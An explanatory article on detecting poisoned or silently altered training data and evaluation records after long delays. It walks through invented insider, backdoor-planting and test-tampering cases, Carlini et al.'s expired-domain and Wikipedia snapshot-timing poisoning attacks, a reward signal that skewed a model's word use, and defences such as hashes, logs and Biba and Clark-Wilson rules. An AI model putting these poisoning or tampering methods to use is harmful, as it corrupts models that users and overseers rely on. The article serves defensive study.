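# Detecting poisoned or silently altered training data long after the fact

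## What silent tampering is and why it is found late

Training data are the examples from which a machine-learning model learns, such as captioned photographs, messages labelled harmful or harmless, or billions of web pages. Tampering is any unauthorised or deceptive change to these data, whether someone alters an existing record or plants a new one. It also includes changes to the records of tests that developers run on a finished model. Because a model's behaviour comes from its examples rather than from rules written by a programmer, changing the examples can change the behaviour without changing the program code.

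Developers catch some tampering within hours because a file won't load or a test score drops sharply. Other tampering is found months or years later, when the model is in use, copies of the dataset have spread and the people who approved it may have left. The time between the tampering and its discovery is called the discovery lag. What an investigator can still find out depends largely on what evidence survived that lag.

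### From web page to test score

Data pass through five stages on the way to a tested model: collection, labelling, storage, training and evaluation. LAION-5B, a public dataset for training image models, is a well-documented example. LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, built it from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. *LAION-5B* (Beaumont, 2022) describes how LAION extracted image addresses that came with a text description, downloaded the images, and used CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits a picture, to remove badly matched pairs. This removed about 90% of more than 50 billion candidates and left 5.85 billion. Nobody picked these by hand, and anyone who publishes a web page can get something into a collection of this kind.

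Labelling gives each record the answer that the model should learn, or a tag that later users can filter by. People often do this by hand, and a dishonest annotator can enter the wrong answer. LAION used a program that estimated how likely each image was to be unsafe, and it was right on about 96% of a hand-labelled test set of 3,000. At that accuracy, a dataset of billions will contain many wrong tags even without an attacker.

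The approved dataset then sits in storage, where anyone with write permission can edit it. LAION-5B has a further weakness because it stores links to images, not the images themselves. A website's owner can replace the picture behind a link after LAION has approved it, without changing the dataset. A hash of the original picture would expose the replacement, because a hash is a short fingerprint computed from data that in practice changes if any part of the data changes. The columns Beaumont lists for the 2022 release hold each image's address, caption, size and several scores, but no hash. LAION (2024) dates its image hashes to early 2023, after Nicholas Carlini and colleagues studied possible poisoning attacks, so the hashes cannot show which picture a link led to in March 2022.

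During training, a program reads the records and adjusts the model's internal numbers until the outputs fit. Someone can give that program a different copy of the data from the one reviewers approved. After training, the influence of each record is spread over all those numbers, and nobody can open the model and read the record back out. Evaluation comes last and produces an evaluation record, which contains the test items, reference answers, transcripts, grades and reported scores. Editing any of these changes what others believe about the model without changing the model.

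### Altered, planted or simply wrong

Suppose an auditor opens an old dataset of messages and finds a death threat labeled "harmless". Any of three events could have produced what the auditor sees. It may be a silent alteration, where the label was right when the dataset's owner accepted it and somebody changed it later without leaving a trace in the ordinary record of changes. It may be a planted record, where somebody submitted the threat and its false label together by the normal route and nobody has touched either since. Or an annotator may have clicked the wrong button by mistake.

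A snapshot, a dated and complete copy of the dataset, can expose a silent alteration because the old label differs from the new one. It doesn't help with a planted record or an annotator's slip, since both were wrong when they arrived and every later copy contains the same error. A difference between two copies also doesn't prove bad intent. A faulty conversion script can rewrite labels after approval, and so can an employee who corrects a label and forgets to log it. Snapshots help establish when a record changed, but determining why requires other evidence, such as access records or a pattern in the changes that no accident would produce.

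Akamai's *AI Data Poisoning Attacks*, an explanatory web page from a security vendor, sorts attacks by whether the attacker adds new data, manipulates existing data or assigns false labels. These categories are less useful to someone investigating months later, because a false label may have been there from the start or may have replaced a true one. The investigator mainly needs to know whether a correct version of the record ever existed.

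Tampering is data poisoning when someone does it to change how a model trained on the data behaves. One possible aim is a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word, phrase, visual pattern or situation.

### Three invented cases

In each of the following cases the tampering happens in month 1 and somebody discovers it in month 10, a lag of nine months.

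In case A, an insider has write access to an approved dataset of 1,048,576 messages, each labeled "harmful" or "harmless". (The total is 2 to the power 20, a convenient size for hash trees.) The insider relabels 200 harmful messages as harmless and 200 harmless messages as harmful. The total number of records and the number under each label stay the same, so a check that only compares counts will pass. A copy of the dataset from before month 1 would still contain the correct versions of all 400 labels.

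In Case B, an outsider with no special access publishes 250 web documents that tie a rare phrase to some unwanted behaviour, and a crawler collects them along with millions of other pages for a language model's training set. That may be enough, since *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) puts the number of files needed to mislead a language model at fewer than 300. Nobody alters the documents after collection, so every snapshot contains them, every hash matches, and there is no earlier, clean version to go back to.

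In Case C, no one alters the training data. A developer runs a safety test 600 times and the model fails 18 times, a failure rate of 3%. Someone then overwrites 12 of the 18 failed runs with passes. The reported rate drops to 1%, with six failures remaining, and a manager who would have held the model back at 3% may well release it. This is tampering but not data poisoning, because the altered records are read by people and not used to train a model.

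### Why nine months can pass

Wrong labels have no effect while they are in storage. Months may pass before the next training run uses the dataset, and more time may pass before the model is released, so much of the delay in finding the fault can occur before any user could encounter it.

Even then the average score hardly changes. The 400 swapped labels in case A are 0.04% of the dataset. If the model learned all of them and mislabeled the same share of new messages, a test of 10,000 messages would show about four extra mistakes. Two training runs on identical, untampered data can easily differ by more than that. A reviewer who rechecks 1,000 records at random has slightly less than a one-in-three chance of finding even one swapped label, and would probably take it for an ordinary mistake. The insider could also choose 400 messages that all concern one group of people. The model may then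 fail badly on that group while its average score stays about the same.

The average score does not reveal the backdoor in case B, because the behaviour appears only with the trigger phrase, and a tester who does not know the phrase has no reason to type it. Running more tests without the phrase does not help. In case C the score does change, from 3% to 1%, but this is the improvement everybody hoped for, and people seldom reopen the transcripts after a good result.

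By month 10 the original data may also be gone, because developers delete old copies to save space or comply with privacy rules, and web pages go offline. The investigator then has to work with whatever somebody happened to keep. Reconciliation, which means comparing two independently kept records of the same thing and explaining every difference, requires a second record. An append-only log, which accepts new entries but does not let anyone change or remove an old one unnoticed, helps only if someone started it before the tampering. Provenance is the documented origin of a record and the steps it went through, leading back to whoever supplied it. Lineage is the documented links from a dataset to the models and later datasets made from it, leading forward to everything the fault may have reached. If the only clue is a misbehaving model, the investigator can attempt traceback, which means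 working from the observed failure to the training records that caused it.

### Two faults in public datasets

Two real datasets show how long a fault can last even where anyone may look. Neither was a poisoning attack.

LAION released LAION-5B on 31 March 2022. Almost 21 months later, in December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that the dataset contained many hundreds of known instances of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Fortune (2023) reports that David Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, began work in September 2023 after another researcher noticed keywords in the image descriptions that suggested such material. No model's misbehaviour led him to the images. He matched fingerprints of the images against those of known abuse images, chiefly with PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that also recognises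 pictures similar to a known one. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view the abuse images, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where possible.

404 Media found public chats in which LAION's leaders showed they knew such material might end up in their datasets, and LAION says it ran its own filters before release. The Stanford team validated only 1,008 live links, about one in every 5.8 million entries, and a filter can perform very well on average and still miss links that rare.

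The clean-up also shows that evidence can disappear before a problem is found. When LAION repeated the search in 2024 with longer lists of hashes, it matched 2,236 links, including Stanford's 1,008, and concluded that the other 1,228 or so were very probably dead. Nobody can examine a picture behind a dead link. LAION could still match these entries because it had stored image hashes in early 2023 for a different purpose, to stop anyone from slipping false images into the dataset. It also complains that it learned of the findings from the press one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. A dataset's owner may therefore be unable to act until some time after others discover a problem.

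The fault in Scots Wikipedia lasted much longer, about seven years for the earliest edits. The site is written in Scots, a language of Scotland related to English. Verdict reports that between 2013 and 2020 a teenager in the United States made over 100,000 edits there, apparently in good faith, by translating individual words and leaving the English grammar unchanged. A Reddit user named Ultach described the problem in a post on 25 August 2020. According to Mental Floss, about a third of the site's 60,000 articles appeared to be the work of this editor, who Ultach said did not speak Scots.

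The faulty text had been public for much of that time. By August 2014 one Wikipedia editor had proposed closing the site, believing it was a practical joke. Ultach looked through the edit history, as Gizmodo describes, and saw how much of the text came from a single account. Wikipedia keeps that history for every article, so the evidence had been available from the first edit. Meanwhile, any developer who used the site's text to teach a model Scots would have taught it a good deal of misspelt English.

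In both datasets, the bad records were already bad when they arrived and nobody changed them later, so they are much more like the planted documents of case B than the swapped labels of case A. Lags in other cases could be longer, because an attacker who wanted to stay hidden would presumably avoid making 100,000 edits under one account name, and faults that nobody has found yet have no measured lag.

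### A fault that OpenAI traced in its own models

Outsiders can seldom measure such a lag for a commercial model because they cannot see the training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published on 29 April 2026, is a rare inside account. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. A check of the model's verbal habits showed that the word "goblin" had become 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers, which did not look especially alarming at the time. The word's frequency rose again, more sharply, with GPT-5.4. A second analysis found that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of those that mentioned goblins.

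The cause was a reward signal, a score that determines which outputs training strengthens. OpenAI had designed this one to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the signal scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without them. The habit then spread to conversations outside the Nerdy setting. According to OpenAI, this happened because some of the model's own outputs became examples for later fine-tuning, the further training of a model on selected material, and passed the habit on. OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause, and a search of that model's fine-tuning data revealed many more mentions of goblins.

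The episode involved no tampering and did little harm, but it is useful evidence about lags because the conditions for an investigation were about as good as they get. OpenAI had the data, the training outputs and the staff, and it could measure the symptom by counting a word, whereas an investigator in case B would not know which word to count. OpenAI still took months to get from first noticing the symptom to finding the cause, and it notes that no sharp drop in a test score pointed to the fault.

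## Comparing independent records of the same data

OpenAI started from an odd word and worked back to its cause. An investigator who still has two separately kept records of the same data doesn't need a symptom, because any difference between them is a clue. Bookkeepers have long worked this way. A business and its bank each record the same payments, and a bookkeeper periodically compares the two records. Many differences turn out to be routine, such as a cheque the bank hasn't processed yet or a fee the business hasn't recorded. Others are mistakes, and a few are theft. The bookkeeper has to explain every difference, since an unexplained one could be any of these.

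In accounting, a "plug" is an unsupported entry that forces two sets of figures to agree, and it can hide what the comparison should reveal. A data engineer does much the same thing by labelling 400 mismatched records "formatting differences" without opening any of them.

A bank's record of a company's transactions is useful for checking the company's books because a dishonest bookkeeper can't edit it. A dataset similarly needs a record that its usual editors can't change, such as the label supplier's own copy of what it delivered or a snapshot held by another team.

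### What each comparison finds in case A

Counting rows is the easiest check. It catches an interrupted upload or a lost file, but not the swaps in case A, which leave the count unchanged.

A control total is the sum of a field over all records, which bookkeepers compute before and after a transfer. For the messages, it could be the total number of characters, which also matches because the insider didn't change the text. Totals per class depend on the labels, but they match too because the insider switched 200 labels in each direction.

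Finer totals would make the insider's work harder. A count per class and month would be off in two months if the messages relabelled as harmless came mainly from one and those relabelled as harmful mainly from the other. But an insider who knows about this check can balance the swaps within each month. Weighted sums have the same weakness. Suppose the auditor writes 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, multiplies each label by its record number and adds the results. If records 10 and 40 are harmful and records 20 and 30 are harmless, the insider can reverse all four labels without changing the sum, because 10 + 40 = 20 + 30.

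Nobody knows a practical way to do this with a modern cryptographic hash such as SHA-256. The auditor computes one hash for each record, covering its number, text and label together, and compares the list with hashes from before month 1. The hashes differ for 400 records and match for the other 1,048,176. Hashing the text without the label would miss all 400 differences, and a single hash of the complete file would show that the file had changed but not which records. At 32 bytes per hash, the list takes up about 34 megabytes, so an ordinary laptop can compare it in seconds.

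*Do You Know Where Your Data's Been?*, by Zhang, Chapman and LeFevre, applies this comparison to single cells of a database table. In its example of a drug trial, one clinic measures a hormone value for every patient and a doctor later corrects one patient's value, so a single row has several origins. Each change produces a provenance record with the old value, the new value and the person responsible. Whoever receives the data compares the current value with the newest provenance record, and a mismatch means that somebody changed the value without recording it. In case A, the table would contain "harmless" where the last recorded label was "harmful". Zhang, Chapman and LeFevre explicitly include insiders among the possible attackers, so the method also needs protection against an insider who rewrites the provenance record to match the altered value. The append-only logs discussed later provide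 that protection.

Comparing the data with the original source can find faults that all these checks miss. If a faulty script garbled some labels when the dataset's owner imported them, every hash computed afterwards will match the garbled labels. Only the supplier's delivery or the annotators' own submissions would still contain the right ones. This comparison also takes the most work, and after nine months the source may have changed for good reasons or disappeared.

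Case C needs only a total for each class. The edited record contains 6 failures instead of the original 18, so comparing totals reveals the change, provided that somebody wrote down the original total somewhere the record's editor couldn't access.

### How large a sample has to be

An auditor who has both lists of hashes has no reason to compare only some of them. Sampling becomes necessary when each comparison takes a lot of work, for instance because a person must look up the original submission or a program must fetch a large file from a remote server.

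Let f be the share of altered records. If the auditor draws n records at random, the probability that none of them is altered is about (1 − f)^n. For a 95% chance of finding at least one altered record, this probability must be at most 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f). If f is 1%, the auditor needs 299 records, or 459 for a 99% chance. The required sample size is almost the same for a dataset of a million messages as for one of a billion.

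The number of records the auditor must check depends on how rare the alterations are. In case A, the altered fraction f is 400 / 1,048,576, or about 0.038%, and the auditor needs about 7,850 records for a 95% chance of finding at least one alteration. For small f, dividing 3 by f gives nearly the same answer. If the insider had changed a single label, the auditor would have to check 95% of the dataset for the same chance.

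The figure of 7,850 also assumes that the auditor recognises any altered record in the sample, which is true when there is a trustworthy earlier version to compare it with. A reviewer who only reads the message and judges whether the label seems right will miss some wrong labels, and one who catches half of them needs about twice as many records. Without the earlier version, a reviewer will also find annotators' honest mistakes. If 1% of the labels were wrong from the start, a sample of 7,850 would contain nearly 80 honest mistakes and, on average, three swapped labels. An auditor who compares the sample with the earlier copy finds only the swapped labels, and then has good reason to run a full comparison.

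### Checking data on someone else's server

The same arithmetic applies when a storage company holds the data. In *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores*, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues (2007) looked for a way to verify that such a company still has the original file without downloading it. The company may be hiding a loss of data to protect its reputation, or it may have deleted rarely opened files to resell the space.

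The owner divides the file into blocks, computes a short tag for each with a secret key, and uploads the blocks and tags together. The owner can then delete the local copy and keep only the keys. To check the file, the owner picks some blocks at random and asks for proof that the server still has them. The server must combine those blocks and their tags into one short answer, which the owner verifies with the keys. Without all the chosen blocks, the server can't produce a valid answer except by guessing the missing data. The request and the answer each take little more than a kilobit, however large the file.

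In *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, the longer journal version, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues calculate that if the server has corrupted 1% of 10,000 blocks, checking 460 at random gives the owner a better than 99% chance of detecting it. That is one block more than the formula above gives. They acknowledge that spot checks are poor at finding small changes. If only one block were bad, the owner would have to check 9,900 for the same confidence.

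In Case A, the number of blocks the owner has to check depends on where the changes are. Suppose the owner stores the messages in 10,000 blocks of about 105 each. If the 400 swapped labels are scattered at random, they fall in about 392 blocks, and checking 75 random blocks gives a 95% chance of finding at least one altered block. If the insider picks 400 neighbouring messages, they fit into four or five blocks, and the owner has to check roughly half the file for the same chance.

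The proposed remedy is to store extra blocks computed with an error-correcting code, which lets the owner rebuild the original when only a few blocks are damaged. An attacker who wants to do lasting damage must then corrupt many blocks, which spot checks are good at detecting. With reasonable settings, the chance that damage is neither noticed nor repaired falls from about one in a hundred to one in ten billion. However, these measures protect the owner against the storage company. If the insider in case A works for the owner and can use the secret key, they can upload the swapped labels with fresh, valid tags, and every later check will succeed.

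### Web content that changes between listing and download

Many web datasets, including LAION-5B, store links to content such as images instead of the content itself. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how easily an attacker could exploit this. They call the attack split-view poisoning because people who later download an image from the list get a different one from the one its compilers saw.

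An attacker can change the pictures at a web address without breaking into the site. A domain name, such as example.org, is rented, and once the owner stops paying, anybody can take it over and put new pictures at the old addresses. To measure this risk, the researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed, and as buyable only if a registrar also offered it for sale. They then ranked the buyable domains by how many images an attacker would control per dollar spent.

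For $1,000, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.05% of the images in LAION-400M, a predecessor of LAION-5B, and 0.61% of those in FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity faces from 2014. Older lists are generally easier targets because more of their domains have lapsed. But COYO-700M, which took nearly a year to compile, was already vulnerable on the day of its release, when an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. Controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, would have cost no more than $60 a year.

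Such small shares can be enough to poison a model. The researchers trained an image model on LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy. They left the captions unchanged because an attacker who owns a domain can't edit the list. In 60% of their attempts, the model assigned a chosen image to the wrong category, and in over 90% it classified a chosen image as unsafe. People were still downloading the old lists. The researchers bought six expired domains for each dataset, returned only error messages, and logged more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

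They then searched, as an investigator would in month 10, for signs that somebody had already carried out the attack. They looked for domains that had changed hands and whose images had also changed since the dataset's release. They had the original files for Conceptual Captions 3M, a Google dataset of 3.3 million captioned images. Among domains with more than ten images, one fitted the pattern, and its new owner was only showing advertisements. Using exact hashes, they found two more, both harmless, where the registration had lapsed for a time and the site had saved its images in a different format.

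LAION-400M was harder to examine because nobody had saved the original image files. The researchers had only the numerical descriptions that CLIP had produced at the time, and used those to judge whether a picture still looked the same. By August 2022, nine months after the version they used as the original, 183 million images no longer matched closely. The researchers looked at a sample of a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious. This is decent evidence against a large attack through expired domains, but weaker evidence against a small one, since over four million domains had at least one changed image.

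### Image hashes and false alarms

The obvious defence is to publish a SHA-256 hash of each image with its address, and have the download program discard any image that doesn't match. Nobody can replace an image unnoticed if the published hashes are sound and the program checks them. But websites often crop images, shrink them or save them in another format for innocent reasons, and each of these changes the hash completely.

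When Carlini and colleagues downloaded Conceptual Captions 3M again in 2023, 2.9 million of its 3.3 million images from 2018 were still online, but only 1.1 million had the original hash. A check that requires an exact match would discard the other 1.8 million. If an attacker had replaced 0.01% of the dataset, or 330 images, an investigator going through the mismatches would find about one replaced image in every 5,500. A perceptual hash, which stays nearly the same when an image is merely resized, would reduce the false alarms, but it would also let an attacker evade the check by constructing a harmful image whose perceptual hash matches that of the original.

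After the researchers contacted them, the publishers of six datasets, including LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B, accepted the false alarms and added SHA-256 hashes of the images. LAION had earlier issued an edition of LAION-5B with hashes of the addresses and captions, but those can't show whether somebody has replaced the picture. The researchers also added a checking option to *img2dataset*, a free program that can download, resize and package 100 million images in 20 hours on one machine. Because the published hashes are of the original files, a developer who kept only the resized pictures can't check them against the hashes later.

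Progress since then has been patchy. Three large collections that appeared after the first version of the paper, including the image links of Falcon RefinedWeb, came without cryptographic hashes. Published hashes also help only if people check them. Two older face datasets, FaceScrub and PubFig, had included hashes for years, but when the researchers examined the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one of the six could verify them.

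Governments have since taken up the advice. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) introduces a joint guide by the US cybersecurity agency, the National Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partners. According to BABL AI's *NSA, CISA, and Allies Release Joint Guidance on Securing Data for AI*, the guide recommends hash checks, formal certification by data and model providers, and regular re-scraping, in which the dataset's curators fetch the web content again. Curators should keep the old hashes when they re-scrape, because a new hash of the content now at an address may certify an image planted by an attacker.

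### Edits timed for a Wikipedia snapshot

An attacker can also exploit a dataset that does store its content. Most developers who train on Wikipedia use the complete snapshots the site publishes. Editors usually remove vandalism from the live site within minutes, but if the snapshot program copies an article before they do, the false text stays in that snapshot permanently.

Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could time false edits to Wikipedia so that a snapshot captures them before they are reversed. In 2022 the English Wikipedia made snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month, and the snapshot program went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. From the timing of one snapshot, the researchers could predict when the next would reach a given article, in most cases to within about half an hour. They also examined 18 months of edits and found that about 32% of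 reversals came more than an hour after the edit. From these findings, they estimated that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The team didn't edit any articles to test these estimates, and they concede that blocked accounts and limits on the rate of editing would keep a real attacker well below them.

A false Wikipedia edit is easier to investigate than a replaced picture because Wikipedia's edit history contains both the edit and its removal, with the time of each. Comparing the snapshot with the article a day or two later would show every passage that editors soon deleted. Much of this will be ordinary vandalism that happened to be present when the snapshot was taken, but a cluster of edits, each made shortly before the program reached that article, would be hard to attribute to chance.

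Wikipedia's operators could do a similar comparison before publishing a snapshot. The researchers suggest holding each snapshot back and applying the corrections trusted editors make in the meantime. By their estimate, editors reverse about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a one-day hold would still let about 10% through.

### Copies that share a source

People outside a company can sometimes make these comparisons too. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, publishes periodic copies of its posts. In *fabricated data in posts xml for multiple all data dumps*, a user describes finding posts in a 2025 copy that looked invented, including an answer dated June 2025 about "SQL Server 2027", a version Microsoft had not released. The user searched for the posts in Stack Exchange's public query database, which should have had the same content, and they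 weren't there, so the mismatch was visible without comparing hashes.

The person who uploaded *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31* to the Internet Archive claims that the company had been adding such material, as a watermark or as poison, since the 30 June 2025 release. The uploader also accuses the company of quietly changing its official checksums, the hashes users verify downloads against, whenever it updated a release. These are one side's claims, and a publisher that corrects a file has to issue a new checksum. But if it overwrites the old one, nobody can use the official list to detect the change, so volunteers keep a separate list.

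Other outsiders may have kept a second record without suspecting tampering. Hash Archive, a public service, stores hashes of files it has fetched from web addresses. An investigator can use them to detect a silent update to any file the service fetched before the update. Dryad, a repository for research data, holds *Wikipedia XML revision history data dumps (stub-meta-history.xml.gz) from 20 April 2017* (2017), a 93-gigabyte deposit that an investigator could compare with Wikipedia's present edit history.

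Multiple copies don't help if they were all made from the altered one. Suppose the owner in case A makes a backup every night and keeps each for 90 days. By month 10, all 90 remaining backups date from long after the swap and contain the same 400 wrong labels. Hashes can fail in the same way. If the storage system computes a new list of hashes each time somebody saves the dataset, the insider's labels get valid hashes almost immediately. An auditor who finds perfect agreement should therefore check when each record was made and what data it was made from.

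In case B, even an independent copy doesn't help, because the 250 documents were harmful from the start. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this limit for general web crawls such as Common Crawl, where nobody has a trusted original to compare with. They mention accepting a caption for an image only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to plant it on many sites. The outsider in case B might pass such a test without extra effort, since 250 documents on 250 websites, all linking the same rare phrase to the same behaviour, would look like independent confirmation.

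## Integrity models of 1977 and 1987 applied to training data

Comparing two copies of a dataset shows an auditor which labels changed, but not whether anyone had permission to change them. Where annotators correct labels every week, most differences will be legitimate. An integrity model helps to tell permitted changes from the rest. It is a set of rules on who may change which data, and by which procedure, so that valid data stay valid. The two best-known models date from 1977 and 1987. They were designed for military planning and business accounts, but a developer can apply both to training data.

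### Biba's levels of trust

Kenneth Biba set out the earlier model in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force. Military computer security then dealt mostly with keeping secrets, and Biba pointed out that some data need protection from tampering even when they aren't secret. For example, a database of transport routes may be open to everyone, but people planning supplies in a national emergency depend on nobody having sabotaged it.

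Biba compared direct sabotage to a knife attack and indirect sabotage to poison hidden in food. The insider in case A sabotages the dataset directly, while the outsider in case B does so indirectly, because the developer's own crawler fetches the documents. Biba wrote that to guard against indirect sabotage, a system has to track where information originally came from and which path it took, now called its provenance.

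Biba's 1977 rules give every program and piece of data a level of trust. Under the strict version, a program may read only data at its own level or above, and may change only data at its own level or below. This prevents information from flowing from a less trusted place to a more trusted one, but a trusted training program could never read a web page, because web pages are less trusted.

Another version, the low-water mark policy, lets the program read anything and lowers its level to match the least trusted data it has read:

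new level of program = min(old level of program, level of data read)

The program may still change only data at or below its current level. Biba proved that information can't gain trust however many programs pass it along, because a program's level is at most that of anything it has read, and anything it then writes to has at most the program's level.

Suppose a developer assigns level 2 to text that its staff have reviewed, level 1 to text from a paid supplier and level 0 to web pages. The training program starts at level 2 and drops to 0 when it reads its first web page, so the trained model gets level 0. If that model labels messages or writes examples for a second model, its output also gets level 0, and so does the second model. These levels are correct, because anyone who publishes a web page might have influenced both models. But they hardly help in case B, because the model would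 have had level 0 even without the 250 planted documents, as would nearly every other large language model.

Biba admitted that the policy is awkward in practice. A program that reads one untrusted file can lose the right to update files it needs, and only a restart restores its level. The training program in the example could no longer update a level-2 record of its own progress.

A variant that blocks nothing is more useful for an investigation. Programs read and write as before, but the system records a "corruption level" for each program and dataset, which is the lowest level of any information that could have influenced it. Labels can also hold more detail than a number. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) applies trust labels to AI agents (programs in which a language model carries out tasks by itself) and lets a label be a set of users. A developer could label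 each dataset with all the suppliers who contributed to it, directly or through another dataset. If the developer learned in month 10 that one supplier was dishonest, the labels would show which datasets and models that supplier might have affected.

Biba also described a ring policy, under which integrity levels never change and programs may read anything but have to check it themselves. This policy relies on programs to process their inputs correctly, according to lecture slides from Purdue University. Letting a filter read web pages and write to an approved dataset relies on the same assumption, which is false in case B.

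No version of Biba's rules stops case A. The insider has permission to edit the approved dataset, so they presumably have the same integrity level as the data and may change any label in it. Biba thought that a person trusted not to leak information was also unlikely to sabotage it. A business can't rely on that, since a dishonest bookkeeper usually has authorized access to the books.

### Clark and Wilson's certified procedures

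David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney addressed the problem of the dishonest bookkeeper in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) reprints the paper with the findings of 38 specialists who spent three days testing it in October 1987.

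Clark and Wilson use the term "constrained data items" for the data that the rules protect, such as account balances or approved labels. Everything else is an unconstrained data item, including whatever a user types in or a crawler brings back. Only a transformation procedure, a program certified for the purpose, may change constrained data. For example, a bank transfer program debits one account and credits another, and it must complete both steps or neither. An integrity verification procedure checks that the constrained data are in a valid state.

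Biba's rules determine which data a person or program may access. Clark and Wilson's rules also determine which program a person may use on particular data, so a clerk who may enter payments still can't open the ledger in a text editor.

The argument for the model works like a proof by induction. If a verification procedure finds the data valid on Monday, and every later change is made by a procedure that keeps valid data valid, the data are still valid on Friday. This requires nine rules. People must judge whether a system meets the certification rules (C), while the computer applies the enforcement rules (E) automatically.

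| Rule | Requirement | In a training pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Verification procedures confirm that constrained data are valid | An auditor compares approved labels with the annotators' submissions |
| C2 | Every transformation procedure turns valid data into valid data | A reviewer tests each cleaning or relabelling script and certifies it for named datasets |
| C3 | Permissions keep duties separate | Whoever proposes a label change can't approve it |
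| C4 | Every transformation procedure logs enough to reconstruct what it did | The log holds the old and new label, script version, user and time |
| C5 | A procedure that takes in unconstrained data makes them valid or rejects them | An import script checks each crawled page or supplier's file |
| E1 | Only certified procedures change constrained data | The storage system refuses direct edits to approved files |
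| E2 | Users run only the procedures they have permission for, on the data they have permission for | An annotator can relabel training messages but not test items |
| E3 | The system confirms each user's identity | Every annotator and engineer has a personal account |
| E4 | Only the person who certifies a procedure may change its permissions, and that person may not run it | A security officer grants access to the relabelling tool but can't use it |

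### Case A under the rules

The insider in case A edits the stored labels directly, which breaks the rule that only certified procedures may change constrained data (E1). If the storage system enforces the rule, the edit fails. If it doesn't, an auditor who later finds 400 changed labels with no matching log entries still knows that the changes broke a rule, without judging whether each new label is plausible.

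The workshop's participants warned that enforcement depends on the underlying operating system. They mentioned "superzapping", changing data with a utility that bypasses the normal controls. Labels kept in an ordinary file that engineers can overwrite have much the same weakness. Biba had already noted in the MITRE report that a control on whole files can't enforce a rule about parts of a file. If engineers need write access to correct a misspelt message, they can also change its label.

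A more careful insider would use the approved relabelling tool. This would not break E1, but the alteration would no longer be silent, because the log would contain 400 entries under the insider's name. Stopping it would depend on separation of duties, the rule that no one person may control every step of a sensitive task. In a purchasing department, one person requests the goods, another orders them, a third confirms their arrival and a fourth authorises payment. The participants considered a separation good if nobody acting alone could cause substantial damage.

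The participants considered a check by two people weak when both merely repeat the same step, and stronger when they reach the same result independently by different methods. An annotator who clicks "agree" on a colleague's label adds little, but one who labels the message without seeing the first answer would probably expose a death threat marked "harmless". The participants also suggested assigning tasks at random and rotating staff, which makes it harder for an insider to choose a friendly reviewer, though two colleagues who collude can still defeat the check.

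A second person's approval also needs to cover the change actually made. *Provable Authority* (2026), which deals with transactions by people, organisations and AI agents, describes the risk that a screen shows one transaction while the system executes another. In case A, a reviewer might approve what looks like 400 spelling corrections while the script also swaps the labels. The paper proposes tying the approval to a digest, a kind of hash, of every important detail of the transaction. For a dataset, the digest would have to cover each record's old and new text and label.

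AI agents make this rule harder to enforce. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites a warning that agents can approve their own requests by routing them through each other. If an insider controls both the agent that relabels messages and the agent that reviews them, two approvals in the log represent one person's decision. Senior staff can also bypass the rule. The essay *a research agenda for secret loyalties*, about models that covertly serve one party's interests, recommends strict access rules for training pipelines that apply to executives too.

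### Checking the data against the world

According to Katzke and Ruthberg, a verification procedure has two parts. In a warehouse, the first is to check that the stock records add up, and the second is to count what is in the bins. The University of Cambridge's *Commercial Security* explains that the second part is possible because business data describe real things that people can count, such as stock or money.

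Training data don't always describe things that can be counted. For the messages in case A, the closest available record to check against is the annotators' original submissions. A developer who checks only internal consistency, such as the totals per class, can run a verification procedure every month and still miss the swaps.

The workshop's group on auditing observed that data become more doubtful the longer they go unverified. It proposed recording the date of each check and reporting any skipped check. Regular checks can be effective even if each one is small. Suppose an auditor compares 1,000 randomly chosen labels with the original submissions each month, starting just after the swap. The first check has about a 32% chance of finding at least one swapped label. The chance rises to 53% after two checks and 97% after nine.

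This assumes that the submissions still exist, that the insider can't edit them, and that someone investigates a single mismatch instead of just correcting the label.

### What the log has to contain

Clark and Wilson require every transformation procedure to write to an append-only log. Each entry must contain enough information to reconstruct the operation, so an entry that says only "400 labels updated" would not be enough. If each entry gives the record number and the old and new label, an investigator in month 10 can reverse the swaps made with the relabelling tool even if every old backup is gone. At 100 bytes per entry, logging a change to all 1,048,576 labels would take only about 105 megabytes.

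The auditing group thought the log should have the strongest protection of any data in the system. It also asked how long the log should be kept, but didn't have time to suggest a period. Log entries and backups that a developer deletes after 90 days are no help in month 10. An insider who can edit the log can erase the evidence much sooner, and preventing that takes separate cryptographic methods.

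### Case B and untrusted input

The 250 documents in case B start as unconstrained data. Clark and Wilson's rule C5 requires the import procedure to turn every possible input into valid data or reject it.

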